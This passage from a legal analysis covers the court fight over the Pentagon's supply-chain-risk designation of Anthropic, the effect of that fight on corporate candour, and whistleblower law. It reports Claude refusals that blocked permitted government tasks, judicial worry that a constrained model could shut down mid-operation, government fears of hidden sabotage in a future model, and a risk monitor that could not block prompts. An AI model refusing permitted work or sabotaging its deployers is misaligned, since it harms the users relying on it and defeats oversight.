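| What counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
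| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | The judges refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In March Lin called the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The D.C. Circuit judges were more cautious in April. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money couldn't repair.

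### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

Lin's strongest evidence was Emil Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials rarely put a complaint about someone's speech in the document that justifies a penalty.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly, and that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think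 we are very close here."

The government's security argument also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then focused on the risk that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

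That is a real problem, but it isn't specific to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its distrust of the company was the only remaining reason to treat Claude differently. Lin also noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

The judge ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to a fair process as well as its right to speak, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by military contractors. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

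### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the Pentagon's need for software that works when it should. He wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

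Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the president and the defence secretary should decide how to balance such risks.

Lin had seen less danger in what were probably the same episodes. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

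The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, quotes the reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It excluded Anthropic only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term.

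Both courts relied on timing, but timing can't show whether Anthropic's speech or its restrictions on military use led to the designation. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had spoken publicly for years without punishment, and Lin pointed out the same about its restrictions. The Pentagon's ultimatum and the public quarrel came at the same time in early 2026, so either could have caused the designation. Michael's memo is better evidence because it gives his reasons, and it supports Lin.

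The courts reviewed different government actions, which makes their rulings easier to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin also considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors. The government might reject a supplier over a contract term and also punish it for embarrassing the administration.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Volokh, she concluded that the statute didn't authorise the action against Anthropic, so she didn't need to decide the free-speech question. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,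 similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that they would probably agree. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Until they decide, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling bars the wider ban and the boycott.

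### What the rulings mean for voluntary candour

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company may freely criticise military AI, but the Pentagon may exclude it for refusing a contract term. The ruling therefore protects Amodei's essays better than it protects Anthropic's red lines. A company that keeps an advertised limit over the Pentagon's objection could lose the contract and be labelled a security risk, and it can avoid both by dropping the limit.

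Supporters of the Pentagon think this is right. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on. His objection is a good reason for buying from another vendor, as Lin allowed, but a poor one for stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude.

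Officials said they had lost trust in Anthropic, and they judged its trustworthiness partly by what it said in public. This also weakens the government's claim that it acted on security and not on speech. In April the D.C. Circuit judges took speech into account too. They thought it would be a substantial imposition to make the Pentagon keep using Claude when Amodei had called the department's statements "straight up lies" in a memo to his staff, which leaked. A cautious chief executive might conclude that even candour with staff is risky.

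It's hard to measure how many companies have said less as a result. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the Pentagon's actions could discourage professional debate. The government answered that Anthropic was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen. Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had protected the company since March. The companies that signed Pentagon agreements in May have published little about their terms, but they might have done the same anyway.

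A legal duty to publish use restrictions would give companies some protection, because the Pentagon couldn't easily treat disclosure as a sign of hostility if every vendor had to disclose. The duty wouldn't help a company that refused the Pentagon's terms, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling would still let officials exclude it for refusing.

The litigation has also made public more about Anthropic's government terms than the company had. According to the Northern District of California order, by January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. As of December 2025, Anthropic's public page on exceptions mentioned only the analysis of foreign intelligence.

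According to the same order, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its Pentagon usage policy and couldn't see how the military used its model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The monitor is a weaker safeguard than the classifiers thezvi described.

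### Employees who reveal contracts or safety failures

If companies become more cautious, the public will depend more on employees. American law protects some of them, but usually only if they report to an official and have evidence of illegality or serious danger.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it could leave out a salesperson who has read the Pentagon contract. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the problem, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports.

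Other laws fill some of the gaps. A general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. A federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about illegality, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety. It's less clear whether that statute covers companies working under other transaction agreements, since it refers to contracts and grants.

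Federal law protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected fraud on shareholders. If a company told investors that it had never relaxed a red line and an employee knew otherwise, she could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law also lets her give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law.

None of this helps much when the contract is lawful. Suppose a Google employee finds that the company has agreed to adjust its safety filters whenever the Pentagon asks. That may be important to the public, but it probably isn't illegal, and she could lose her job for revealing it. If the clause is classified, she could also go to prison. Her safest course would be to take it to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and neither has to tell the public.

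European law protects whistleblowers somewhat more. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They can protect someone who goes public after officials fail to act, or when the danger is imminent, but they don't override national rules on classified information.

Private agreements can silence people even where the law would protect them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Contracts can't lawfully stop people from reporting crimes to the government, but an employee who could lose most of her savings may not want to risk a court case over which reports are protected.
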